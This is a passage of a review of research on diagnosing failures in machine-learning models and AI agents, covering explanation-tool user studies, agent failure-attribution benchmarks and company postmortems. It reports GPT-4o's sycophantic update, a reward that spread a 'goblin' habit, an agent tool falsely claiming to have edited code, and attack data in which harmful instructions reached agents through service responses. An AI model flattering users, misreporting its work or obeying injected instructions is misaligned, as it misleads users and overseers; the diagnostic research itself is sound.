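| Two features held the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different labels | 1 |

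The researchers asked a question about each problem and counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as noticing it. For the problem noticed most often, they asked directly whether the model would work on current data. The last four rows list faults that the researchers planted in the data. Participants noticed these in 11 of 44 chances, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

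Some participants used the charts to explain away results that should have worried them. One saw the peak in predicted income at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages in the data, found they agreed with SHAP, and reported full confidence. But the averages and the SHAP scores came from the same corrupted data, so comparing them could not expose the fault. This looks like confirmation bias, though one person's reasoning is not enough to establish that.

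A follow-up survey did measure overtrust. The researchers showed the same models to 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the features with the smallest effects appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for deployment than the others did, and few people in either group mentioned any suspicion. Overall, about two thirds rated the model favourably. More experienced participants were less inclined to accept the nonsensical charts.

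Participants may have relied on the model's good test results instead of the charts, and their survey ratings had no consequences. The result still shows that people can sense something wrong with an explanation and recommend the model anyway, as some quality testers did in the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues.

People read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and with less effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when its charts were nonsensical. This is evidence for readable models, but the two groups saw different models, because calculating SHAP scores for the additive one took too long. As Chen and colleagues point out, Kaur and colleagues had no group without explanations. The low detection rates therefore don't show that the tools are useless, only that they are not enough. In the later experiment with crowd workers, both tools helped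 people recognise the missing ages.

### Whether a visible model makes mistakes easier to notice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people that tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. The researchers built the models to give identical predictions for every apartment in the experiment, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

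Each participant in the first experiment saw 12 apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The model was badly wrong about the last two apartments, which had odd features such as three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow the model more closely when it was right, and people who could see a formula were worse at correcting the two large mistakes. A second experiment, with prices closer to the national average, gave much the same results.

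In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a detectable difference. The 2021 version of the paper suggests two reasons. People who had just worked out the model's prediction may have stuck to that number, and the details of the formula may have distracted them from the apartment's odd features. The fourth experiment, which left out the initial estimates and warned some participants that an apartment was unusual, supports the second reason. Without the warning, participants who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who didn't see it, but with the warning they did just as well.

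These experiments were large and preregistered, so the finding deserves more weight than most in this field. But the participants were members of the public working with a pricing formula, and they could notice a mistake without knowing its cause. The finding is also consistent with the pneumonia example, where a doctor could find the bad asthma rule by studying the model directly. People judging outputs one at a time may do better to look at each case before they look at the model.

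### Single mistakes: examples from the training data

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people who did not know the Indian script Kannada to judge whether a classifier had correctly identified handwritten Kannada digits. Participants saw 36 digits, half of them misclassified, each with three training examples of the digit the classifier had predicted.

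One group saw the examples most similar to the digit in question, as measured by the classifier's internal features. This can hide a mistake, because an unusual 4 that has been classified as a 6 will appear beside unusual 6s that resemble it. The other group saw examples close to the average image of the digit the classifier reported, especially in the regions that matter most for recognising it. A misclassified 4 is easier to spot beside these more typical 6s.

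People who saw typical examples judged 70 per cent of the cases correctly, compared with 65 per cent for the other group, and took about 13 seconds per case instead of 16. They did not rate the examples as more helpful or the system as more trustworthy. Kaur and colleagues' participants had been confident even though they missed most of the faults, so people's own ratings can be too high or too low.

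Every group saw examples, so the experiment compares two explanations but does not show how much either helps compared with no examples. The examples may also have helped mainly by teaching people what Kannada digits look like. That helps people notice a mistake, but it does not tell a developer why the classifier made it.

### Single mistakes: agents and training runs

An AI agent that writes software can fail after dozens of steps, and the record of a run may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger that shows this record as a conversation, with a one-sentence summary of each step and a history of the changes to the code. A developer can pause the agent and edit its instructions.

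Researchers divided 12 students and doctoral candidates into two groups, one using AgentStepper and the other reading the log files in an ordinary editor. The groups had similar median scores on questions about what an agent had done, at 67 and 64 per cent. Participants then had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs in the programs that run agents. Three of five AgentStepper users found each bug, compared with one of six people using the logs. The researchers excluded a sixth AgentStepper user, who already knew the agents.

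Hutter and Pradel report these differences as statistically significant. But if the tool made no difference and the same four of the 11 people would have found a given bug anyway, dividing them into groups at random would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The two bugs together are somewhat stronger evidence, although the same people looked for both.

AgentStepper's history of changes is a plausible reason for the benefit. In one case, the agent's tool reported that it had changed the code when it had not, and the history made this visible. Average frustration was 2.4 out of 7 with AgentStepper and 5.4 with the logs, but the comprehension scores suggest that people can find a tool pleasant without diagnosing more accurately.

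A language model can also write the explanation. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) compared three ways of presenting a coding agent's failure to ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs. One was a structured report with a diagram of the run, a cause chosen from a fixed list of failure types, and suggested fixes.

| What people received | Cause identified by developers | Cause identified by others | Developers' confidence (of 7) |
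|---|---|---|---|
| The raw record | 42% | 18% | 3.2 |
| The raw record and a chatbot's explanation | 68% | 52% | 4.8 |
| The structured report | 89% | 76% | 6.1 |

The chatbot is a useful comparison because most developers already have one. It accounts for 26 of the 47 percentage points between the raw record and the structured report.

The rest of the gain is less certain. Each person saw only one failure in each form, so every percentage for developers is based on ten answers. Participants could also have copied the right answer from the report if the graders used its list of causes. Some figures in the paper also conflict. In the discussion, Joshi attributes 43.8 per cent of the agent's failures to planning, but the table of failures lists only one of the 32 in that category.

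In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a diagnosis is partly wrong. Their tool, DEFault++, looks for coding faults in transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. It measures how each component behaves during training, then reports whether there is a fault, which component contains it and what caused it.

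Twenty-one people with experience of transformers read four written scenarios based on real faults and chose a repair for each. Each person had the diagnosis for two scenarios and only the logs and other evidence for the other two. The diagnosis identified the right component every time but the right cause only once.

| Faulty component | Cause in the diagnosis | Right repair without diagnosis | Right repair with diagnosis |
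|---|---|---|---|
| Mask controlling which words the model can use | Right | 8 of 12 | 9 of 9 |
| Positions of words | Wrong | 4 of 9 | 10 of 12 |
| Stored results for earlier words | Wrong | 7 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Choice of layers that use only nearby words | Wrong | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 |
| Total | | 24 of 42 | 35 of 42 |

The diagnosis seems to have helped even when it gave the wrong cause, probably because knowing which component is faulty rules out most of the possible repairs. Jahan and colleagues treat the difference as an estimate and report no significance test. Participants estimated their own working time, so the study cannot show whether the tool made them faster. Choosing a repair is also easier than finding the faulty lines and rewriting them.

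The choice of scenarios favours DEFault++. In a separate test on 11 real faults, it named the right component for eight, but the study with people included no case in which it named the wrong one. Such a case might have left participants worse off than having no diagnosis. Their confidence gives some reason to worry about this. In the last scenario, where the diagnosis gave the wrong cause, a third of the people who saw it still chose the wrong repair, yet confidence rose by 0.75 points on a five-point scale. In the first scenario, where the diagnosis was entirely right and everyone who saw it chose correctly, confidence rose by only 0.36 points.

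## Tests on real failures of language models and agents

When a language model fails at an ordinary task and nobody has planted the fault, researchers have to infer the cause. They can check the inference only against other people's judgement, or by changing the supposed cause and running the task again. The fault is also harder to locate, because an AI agent may take hundreds of steps on one task and make several mistakes, some of them harmless, whereas an image classifier gives one output per image. ErrorMap can sort such failures into categories and AgentStepper can make a long run easier to read, but neither tests whether a suspected cause produced the failure.

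### One wrong token

Tan and colleagues looked inside models for the causes of benchmark failures. Their contrastive method takes Δℓ, the wrong token's logit minus the right token's, and divides it among the words of the prompt and the text the model has already written. Words with positive scores pushed the model towards the wrong token, and words with negative scores pushed it towards the right one.

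The failures came from small open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters. To find the wrong token, the researchers had four language models each identify the earliest point where the answer went wrong, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would correct the rest of the answer. They also required Δℓ to be above 1, partly because rounding errors can shift logits by about 0.5.

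| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Failures with a clean token pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks for agents | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% |

Only about 196 of the 926 failures met all the conditions. The rest include failures that changing a single token would not fix, such as a bad plan carried out over many steps. The results therefore describe the failures that suit this method best.

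Two of the researchers studied heat maps of the clean cases. On every benchmark except MATH, the heat map alone revealed a pattern in most cases. The most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to relevant input. In one example, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without any commas. After "In the land of thy golden halls", Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma instead of "and". The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, but its score was not negative in Qwen3-0.6B, while it was clearly negative in Qwen3-4B.

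Other failures came from giving too much weight to irrelevant input. In one programming task, two numbers could come in either order, so the code had to start counting from the smaller one. Qwen3-0.6B wrote code that started from the first number, "a", and the heat map showed a strong influence from an "(a" earlier in the prompt.

Sometimes the model took the relevant words into account but still made a mistake. One prompt asked Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request and then answer it, with each suggested name in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model copied the next word of its instructions, "First", instead of writing the brackets. The words about brackets had strongly negative scores in the heat map, so it did not explain the mistake. An attribution graph showed that these words outweighed the support for "First" about halfway through the network, but later layers added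 more support for "First". Its final logit was 5.25 higher than that of the brackets, which means odds of about 190 to 1.

The graphs left many mathematics failures unexplained. In one, the model had to calculate 1.0175 to the power of 20 and wrote 1.40 instead of 1.41. A heat map can show which numbers influenced the last digit, but not where the arithmetic went wrong. Tan and colleagues think finding the error would require tracing individual neurons.

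The heat maps have some experimental support. Hiding the highest-scoring words, about two on average, was enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token. This confirms that those words contributed to the mistake and suggests which part of a prompt a developer should rewrite. Hiding words cannot confirm that the model neglected one, because hiding an ignored word would change nothing.

The evidence for neglect comes mainly from comparing models. The larger Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, avoided most of the IFEval mistakes, and in those cases the instructions' scores became clearly negative. Where the larger models made the same mistake, the scores hardly changed. Over the training of another model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, the preference for the wrong token also shrank as the scores moved towards the right token. These changes are partly expected, because the scores approximately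 add up to Δℓ, which is negative whenever a model prefers the right token. It is more informative that the instructions accounted for some of the change.

### Which agent and which step

An agent's failure can be hard to notice. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied agents that served simulated airline and shop customers. In many failed runs, the agent stopped before finishing, reported no error and wrote a fluent reply. A language model that judged whether each run had succeeded called 99 per cent of all runs failures. A score based on the agent's activations did better, ranking a random failed run above a random successful one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure fell to 62 per cent when the researchers excluded every run with an error message from a tool.

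Once a developer knows that a run failed, the next task is failure attribution, which in a multi-agent system means finding the responsible agent as well as the step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, they choose the earliest:

(i\*, t\*) = the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

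Here τ is the run, Z is 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected. The steps before t stay the same, and the steps after t change so that they are correct too.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems on questions that required searching the web or reading files. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. The labelling took 84 hours, or almost half an hour per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

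The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent most often when it saw the whole log at once, averaging 53.5 per cent accuracy. It named the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, averaging 14.2 per cent. Random guessing would average about 21 per cent for the agent and 12 per cent for the step, so GPT-4o was useful for finding the agent but little better than guessing at finding the step. On logs of more than 90 steps, its accuracy on the step was close to zero.

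A developer may still learn from many such answers taken together. In the one hand-built system, all three ways of prompting GPT-4o correctly identified the agent most often at fault, which could be enough to decide which agent to improve first.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on part of Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52.4 per cent of the short transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3 per cent of the long ones. These percentages imply test sets of about 63 short and 28 long transcripts. With only 28 transcripts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.8's score is about 21 to 57 per cent, so the ranking of the leading models is unreliable.

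### What a small model's activations contain

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models that name the wrong step still contain the information needed to find the right one. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the activations of seven small models reading the transcripts. A probe's answer is the step it scores highest. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best of three prompting methods found the right step in 14.3 per cent of short transcripts, while the probe found it in 47.6 per cent. On long transcripts, the figures were 7.1 and 28.6 per cent.

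The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", which overstates the evidence. Unlike the prompted models, the probes were trained on transcripts with the right step marked, so they could have picked up regularities in the labels, such as how far into a run the marked step usually falls. The researchers also trained probes at two points in every layer. If they chose the best one by its test score, the result would be too high, especially with only 28 transcripts.

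A second experiment gives their interpretation some support. Certain attention heads tended to focus on the mistaken step, and the researchers fed the step these heads focused on into the part of the network that writes the answer. Qwen2.5-7B then identified the right step in 30.2 per cent of short transcripts but only 10.7 per cent of long ones. The researchers had used labelled transcripts to find these heads too.

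Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, point out that the step that looks worst may only be a consequence of the mistake. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked on the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. It spent the later steps on failed attempts to recover, which look more like errors than a plausible click does. Their method, SOAP, first gives each step a score Sᵢ for how far its activations depart from the usual pattern. It then calculates

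S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

where Bᵢ is the average score of later steps, weighted by how strongly each one draws on step i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The failed attempts thus count as evidence against the click that led to them. With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the right step in 47.6 per cent of short runs and 34.5 per cent of long ones, compared with 39.7 and 21.8 per cent for the best prompting method. It learns the usual pattern from failed runs without labels, although the researchers did use some labelled runs to choose settings such as γ.

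Some of the difficulty comes from incomplete records. Who&When keeps what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21 per cent of Who&When's cases. They collected 220 failures with complete records. An agent that investigated these found the right step 30 per cent of the time, or 33 per cent when it could also rerun the system to test its hypotheses. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy was 17 per cent. Developers can usually see the full records of their own systems, so they should do better than the Who&When results suggest.

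### Hundreds of steps and many mistakes

A long failed run contains many errors that did not cause the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), people marked every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. Each run had one critical error. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 62 per cent, and 31 per cent persisted to the end. The remaining 7 per cent were never repaired but had no effect. One example is a miscount of search results that no later step used.

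The TrajDebug method tries to follow each error in the same way. It counts something as an error only if it can quote both the mistaken statement and the instruction or earlier result that the statement contradicts. It then checks whether the agent corrected the error and whether the error left a lasting effect, such as a wrong order the agent had already submitted. A language model chooses the critical error from those that remain. A corrected error can also remain if the correction took up more than half of the run.

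Across seven sets of failures, TrajDebug found the critical step 34.1 per cent of the time, compared with 31.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a single plain prompt. The advantage was greater on long programming tasks averaging 120 steps, where TrajDebug scored 24.4 per cent and Gemini 17.4 per cent. Qi and colleagues also turned the diagnoses into advice and had the agents retry the failed tasks, which raised success by 10.8 per cent on average. Success on a retry is closer to what a developer wants than a match with a label, because developers diagnose failures in order to fix them.

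*LongRCA Bench*, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), is a larger collection of long failed runs. Its 1,140 runs average 156 steps, and the step labelled as the root cause comes a median of 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded the price of a room for one night as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected a mistake in the food budget but left the room price unchanged.

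With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2 per cent of the runs, and the researchers' own method found it in 24.1 per cent. Their method summarises the run in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and compares each step with the instruction the agent had received, to check whether the mistake was already in the instruction. It named the responsible role correctly in 51.1 per cent of runs, but always naming the most common role for each type of task would be correct in 40.3 per cent. Using the method with stronger models helped only a little. On a sample of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.0 per cent and Kimi K3 reached 31.5 per cent.

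People also find these runs hard to diagnose. When two annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3 per cent of pairs, and in 38.1 per cent their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the researchers removed 60 runs that remained ambiguous or had inadequate labels. Even so, a model that misses the official step may have chosen one that a careful person would also choose. Agreement was much higher for the customer-service runs that Qi and colleagues labelled, so the ambiguity depends on the task.

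### What a label measures

Annotators may also disagree because they define the cause differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 10 and a fact-checking agent approves it at step 12. A developer could reasonably repair either agent. Under the rules of LongRCA Bench, the cause is step 10, because the error entered the run there and no later step removed it. For Chen and colleagues, the cause is step 12, because they define the decisive step as the point where failure becomes inevitable.

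The definition in Who&When has a different problem because it assumes that everything after the corrected step goes right. Under a literal reading, almost any early mistake is decisive, even one that the agent repaired two steps later, because a run that is correct from that point on will succeed. Annotators therefore have to use their judgement to leave out harmless mistakes. LongRCA Bench deals with this by requiring that the error is still unrepaired at the end.

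Labels can also make a method look better than it is. In the customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied, a rule that always picks the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time without reading the run. Most of these agents had given up while they could still have completed the task. No action had caused the failure, so the convention was to label the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end. Only 66 of the 596 failures contained an action that made success impossible, as confirmed by replaying the run. On those, the last-step rule was hardly better than chance.

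Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule that uses position alone:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

By this measure, the tested methods brought no improvement on runs where the agent gave up. Several published methods still had a clear advantage on other datasets.

### Reading the transcript or running it again

A person or model who reads a transcript can see that an error came before a failure, but not whether the failure would have happened without it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows how this can mislead, using data on attacks against AI agents. In 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks, the harmful instruction arrived in a response from an online service. This figure mostly reflects the test's design rather than a special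 vulnerability to such responses, because 84.6 per cent of the tasks delivered the instruction that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files and similar sources, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

*ReplayRCA*, by Canale and Soulis (2026), scores a diagnosis by its effect. The failures come from a simulated online shop, where agents do tasks such as paying customers for late deliveries. A second model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The program restores the shop to its state just before that step and carries out the new action, and then the original agent continues by itself. It does this five times, and another five times with the original action as a control. The score is

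causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The control matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help. When the researchers restarted runs from a random step and changed nothing, 27.7 per cent succeeded.

One study tested 13 models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, at 51.3 percentage points, but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Always choosing the last step works well on some labels, but forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to do so here lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1.

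Reading an agent's run and rerunning it can lead to different conclusions. In a run that Canale and Soulis describe in outline, an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Suppose it also mistypes an order number at step 22, gets an error message and immediately tries again. The rerun results in this example are invented.

| Change to the run | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
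|---|---|---|---|
| Read the policy at step 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +40 |
| Type the right order number at step 22 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Pay the right refund at step 40 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +100 |

An annotator who looks for the earliest decisive error would label step 5. In the reruns, step 40 scores highest, because the agent often miscalculates the refund even after reading the policy. The annotator assumes the agent does everything else right after the correction, while the reruns use the real agent with its other weaknesses.

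Step 40's higher score doesn't make it the better place for a lasting repair, because correcting the refund there helps one customer and the agent may skip the policy again with the next. The reruns suggest fixing both the failure to read the policy and the calculation. They also rule out step 22, which a reader might well have chosen because it produced the only error message. With five attempts each, two successes against none could easily be luck, so the developer needs more runs before relying on the result for step 5.

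The result was similar for a real run of 44 steps, where the e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models replaced the e-mail at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five without the change. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded three times, compared with none without the change. A benchmark with a single correct label would have marked one of these repairs wrong.

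Canale and Soulis also scored the models by how often they chose the step that most of the other models chose, using that step as a substitute for a label. GPT-6 Astra ranked first by this measure but eighth by causal repair, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43. This is weak evidence against labels, because the ranking by causal repair is unreliable. The individual repairs are more informative. Repairs at the most popular step averaged 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 at other steps, so agreement helps predict where a repair will work, although many repairs at other steps work too.

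For at least one model, explaining a failure afterwards is also easier than preventing it. In a second test, models followed the runs as they happened and could replace one action before it took effect. They were not told whether the run would fail. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 when it had read the whole run. It often intervened early by making the agent read a document, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The three other models given both tests showed no significant difference between them.

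### How faithful a rerun has to be

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should support the claim with reruns, or with a method that reruns have validated. The researcher saves the state of the system partway through a run, changes only the history that the agent sees, and lets it continue. They distinguish four kinds of change:

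- repairing an earlier error in the history
- attributing the same text to a different source, such as the user instead of a tool
- replacing the history with neutral text of the same length
- inserting an error that was not there

If repairing the error makes the agent succeed but neutral text does not, the error itself probably mattered, rather than the length of the history. But an error may have changed something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file. Editing the history would not restore the file, so the researcher would have to start from before the deletion to measure the error's full effect.

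The proposed standard also requires researchers to measure how closely a restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measurement reported for any of the earlier methods they examined. They tested their own software on 24 saved states, using a fixed sequence of actions instead of a language model. Some of the tools failed at random, as real ones do. Five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state did not include the position of the random-number generator, so the copies all had the same wrong sequence of tool failures. Saving that position removed every difference from the original run.

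A researcher who only compared the copies with one another would have missed this. The final result of the task was the same in every case, but a language model might respond to a failed tool less predictably than a fixed sequence of actions does, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. ReplayRCA avoids this problem because its simulated shop has no random tool failures, and the program checks that every earlier result comes out identical before it changes anything.

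Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers, because the same input can produce different outputs. The researcher must then run both versions many times and compare how often each succeeds. Replay is also harder when an agent has taken real actions. A researcher can reset a simulated shop to the moment before a refund, but a developer whose agent has paid real customers needs a copy of the system for the test.

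## Case reports from systems in use

When a released product fails, its developers can often restore the previous version before they know the cause. Some later publish an account of what went wrong. A case report can show that a method of diagnosis worked once under real conditions, but not how often the method fails, because developers seldom publish investigations that didn't find the cause. If a company tried a method on 20 failures and wrote only about the two it explained, readers wouldn't know about the other 18.

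### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The first two cases involve research models, not products, although both teams copied the design of well-known systems. Zech and colleagues first asked whether performance was good enough at a new hospital. They trained a network on images from the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), holding back a fifth of the patients for testing. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

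The model's AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, both well below its AUC on the combined test set. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, so a model could greatly raise its combined AUC by telling the two sources apart. Ranking patients by hospital system alone, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

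The researchers then trained another network to identify the hospital system, and it was right about 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Heat maps showed that it relied partly on a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would probably not have hidden the hospital system. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image each indicated the right system with at least 95 per cent certainty, although a region's score also reflects its surroundings. The researchers found other clues only by looking through the images themselves. For example, the emergency department at Mount Sinai used a different make of portable scanner from the wards, and its images were stored with inverted colours.

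These heat maps explain the network that identifies the hospital, not the one that detects pneumonia. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested the diagnostic model itself. They trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors, with positive images from one collection and negative images from another. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Neither simpler models nor a stricter definition of a positive case eliminated this loss.

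Heat maps highlighted the left and right markers, but also the lungs, the edges of the image and arrows drawn on it. The heat maps alone could not show whether the markers affected the predictions, so the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

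Neither team repaired its model. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing images the same way as the hospitals that will use the system. They also warn that testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could identify a patient's sex at new hospitals too, so a model that used sex as a clue to COVID-19 might pass the test if the two were linked in the same way there.

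### An over-agreeable update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to please the user is called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in most of the company's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable results over the testers' impressions and judged performance good enough for release, but none of its evaluations for release measured sycophancy.

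The A/B test had a weakness that more users would not have fixed. The test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and part of the update's training had rewarded answers similar to ones users had given a thumbs-up. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the same ratings then make this look like an improvement.

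OpenAI suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial together caused the problem, and that the user ratings weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. It does not report retraining the model with any of these changes removed, so this remains a plausible hypothesis. OpenAI did not need to confirm it to repair the model. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. Restoring the old version removes a fault that came with the update but does not show which part of the update caused it.

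OpenAI also added sycophancy evaluations to its checks on whether a model is ready, and committed to blocking a release over a behavioural problem even when the A/B results are good.

### Why GPT-5 models mentioned goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a less harmful habit much further back. It begins with complaints that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its metaphors and asked colleagues to count them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since GPT-5.1's release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

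After GPT-5.4 appeared, OpenAI used error analysis and found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. These answers made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other answers.

To find the cause, the company compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but answers that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the answer again would show how much the word itself affected the score.

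The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when that personality was not in use. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy personality to responses without it. It also found many mentions of goblins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, and notes that such examples can include earlier models' outputs, which would reinforce the habit.

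OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of the training data. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, so OpenAI suppressed the symptom by adding an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding product. The changes to training address the suspected cause, but OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after them, so it has not yet shown that they work.

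### Faults outside the model

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

| Fault | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers | Corrected the routing |
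| A wrong setting disrupted the choice of tokens | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Restored the old setting |
| A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Replaced an approximate search for the most probable tokens with an exact one |

Anthropic's evaluations did not clearly show the decline. The routing fault at first affected only 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. If being sent to the wrong server reduced the share of good answers from 80 to 60 per cent, the overall share would fall by 0.16 percentage points. A test with 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and reducing that to 0.16 points would take about 240,000 questions. In the worst hour, when the fault affected 16 per cent of requests, the overall share would have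 fallen by 3.2 points.

Individual users could fare much worse than average, because someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Anthropic explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which made the faults harder to detect in evaluations. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

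The compiler bug shows how repairing one bug can expose another. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, corrected it and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a bug in the approximate search. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers isolated it in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. An explanation of what Claude had learned would not have helped, because the bug was not in the model's weights.

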